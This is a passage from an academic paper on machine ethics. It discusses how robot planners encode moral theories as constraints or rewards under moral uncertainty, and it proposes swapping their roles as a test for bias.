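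Michael Smith, who co-wrote the paper about the skier, developed this into a more precise challenge. Moral judgements vary in certainty and in importance, which a planner represents as the credence C_i and the score W_i. A desire seems to vary only in strength. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that an old promise matters by 2 points and a credence of 0.3 that an animal's pain matters by 6. Credence times score is 1.8 in both cases, so desires of that strength would represent the two judgements identically. But if she became certain of both, the promise would count for 2 points and the pain for 6.

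Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some forms of non-cognitivism have enough structure to represent both certainty and importance. He draws on the idea that to judge murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. How strongly someone is *for* blaming can then represent certainty, and how much blame she is for can represent importance. He also argues that non-cognitivists need this kind of structure anyway to explain how moral sentences work inside longer ones, such as "if lying is wrong, so is getting your brother to lie".

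The reply has its own difficulties. Michael Ridge once explained moral certainty by strength of motivation, but later saw problems with this that he thinks also affect Sepielli's approach. One is that certainty has a maximum, a credence of 1, but it is hard to say what the maximum strength of a motive would be. Ridge's later proposal lets expressivists say exactly what their opponents say about certainty, but *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* argues against that proposal too. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal ambivalence*, suggests that conflicting attitudes towards the same thing can play the part of moral doubt.

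MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord write in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, that even non-cognitivists generally agree that a metaethical theory must explain moral uncertainty and not explain it away. The planner's arithmetic requires only two separate scales, so a designer can use credences without first deciding whether moral claims are true or false. She does need a metaethical commitment to program the agent to look for the one true reward, as Abel and colleagues do.

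Stacking theories as constraints fits some versions of pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral principles. If all of these principles are absolute requirements, a policy should pass every test. But Ross, who was a pluralist, thought that one duty can override another, which a conjunction of tests does not allow.

A relativist holds that moral claims are true only relative to something such as a society's code. This view alone doesn't require anyone to obey several codes at once. A relativist might still favour stacking codes as a truce between communities, but the reason would then be the value of peace or fairness.

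Someone who believes that only one ethical theory is true, but doesn't know which, also has a reason to stack theories: a policy that passes every theory's test is permissible if any one of those theories is true. This is useful when such a policy exists and following it sacrifices little. But unlike the pluralist, she has a reason to drop a test if it excludes an option that would do great good and she thinks the theory behind it is probably false.

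### The task as a neutral reward

Svegliato and colleagues have a direct answer to the charge that their framework favours the theory used as the constraint. Their reward represents only the task, so no moral theory is put at a disadvantage by being used as the reward. This is convincing for a robot that delivers pizza, because the owner's rights compete only with a customer's convenience, and few people would think it unfair to the customer to put the rights first.

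The blood delivery is different because delay can harm the patient. If the designer treats travel time as a non-moral cost, the harm-based theory is represented only as a preference for speed, and the planner excludes every policy that fails the duty test before it counts the patient's interests. She can add a second test that limits harm to the patient, but only if she notices that the task has moral stakes. A utilitarian would deny that any task is morally neutral, because everyone's convenience counts towards total utility.

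Giving the moral test priority over the task assumes a substantive view about how much weight morality should have. Knoks and Slavkovik describe morality and self-interest as separate domains in which the same act can receive opposite verdicts. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also an overall "ought" that takes every domain into account. A planner that maximizes the task reward only among moral policies puts morality first in every conflict, even when avoiding a minor wrong means losing most of the reward. Many people would accept this priority for robots.

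Svegliato and colleagues also defend the separation on practical grounds. Because the task and the ethics are in separate modules, developers can inspect and replace the ethics without rebuilding the rest. Nashed and colleagues add that, under the Golden Rule, a developer can add or remove the model of one affected agent without changing the judgements about the others. These are advantages over a reward that combines task time and trespass. But replacing duty with utilitarianism in the constraint module only changes which theory has the veto.

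A more general defence is that every way of combining theories takes some position on ethics. Ecoffet and Lehman expect there to be a range of reasonable algorithms, each giving up different desirable properties, and they do not argue that any one is best. Adding up expected scores leaves out absolute duties. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, points out that even the Borda rule is open to the objection that it implicitly gives numerical scores to theories that only rank options.

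This defence is correct, but it doesn't make all the positions equally defensible. A credence-weighted sum lets the designer's beliefs affect the result, and she can argue about the scale on which she compares the theories. When one moral theory is a strict constraint and another is the reward, her beliefs have no effect once she has assigned the roles. This suits a designer who is certain that the theory used as the constraint has priority, but if she is unsure, it replaces her credences with a ranking she may not have intended.

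The charge of bias is therefore strongest when it concerns decisions under moral uncertainty. Constraints and rewards are not each tied to one family of first-order theories, since utilitarianism can be a constraint and duties can be scores, and using credences does not require belief in moral truth. But a moral theory used as a constraint takes priority over one used as a reward, whatever the credence in each, up to any tolerance the designer allows. This is also true when the theory in the reward role is represented only by a task that affects people's welfare.

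### Equal roles and a swap test

The simplest remedy is to give all the moral theories the same role, but the task reward can still favour one of them. In the blood delivery, when both tests have a tolerance of 10, every policy passes and the robot crosses because that is fastest. Crossing is also the policy that the harm-based theory ranks highest, so that theory has an advantage even though the designer treated both alike. To remove this advantage, she would need tighter tolerances or a rule for choosing among the passing policies that doesn't reward speed.

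If the designer encodes both theories as scores, her credences affect the plan, but each theory must assign a number to every step. Kolker and colleagues' planner gives theories the same role without requiring numbers from all of them, but the designer can't use her credences.

Dargasz proposes programming reasons instead of choosing between families of theories. Her agent links facts to obligations, so that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. It learns which obligation has priority in a conflict from a human judge's corrections. People often act competently on reasons without a complete moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik's analysis partly supports her, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that people's deaths are a reason to donate to a medical charity and disagree only about why.

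But a fixed priority is also a moral position. If rescue always comes before not pushing someone off the bridge, the robot will attempt a rescue with a 1 per cent chance of success even when doing so will almost certainly push someone off. Dargasz discusses the criticism that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

A designer who keeps separate roles can at least test how much they matter by solving the problem again with the roles swapped. In the blood delivery, a robot that may not randomize asks under both arrangements if the constrained theory's tolerance is at least 2 and less than 10. Outside that range, the two arrangements give different policies.

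If the robot may randomize, it matters more which theory is the constraint and which is the reward. With a tolerance of 5 and duty as the constraint, the robot crosses on four trips in nine and asks on the rest. With the same tolerance and harm as the constraint, it takes the detour on three trips in eight and asks on the rest. The two arrangements agree only at a tolerance of about 1.82, the smallest at which a policy can pass both tests.

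Since the two tolerances have different units, the designer should vary them separately and report the whole range of results. She also has to write each theory both as a constraint and as a reward, which is easy for the scores in this example but difficult for an absolute prohibition, because it has no natural finite score. The rank swaps published by Grandi and colleagues and by Kolker and colleagues are similar tests. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document a system's moral requirements and their limits for its owners, and the same document could include the results of a swap. If the robot's choice changes across tolerances that the people affected consider reasonable, the designer owes them a moral argument for the roles she chose.
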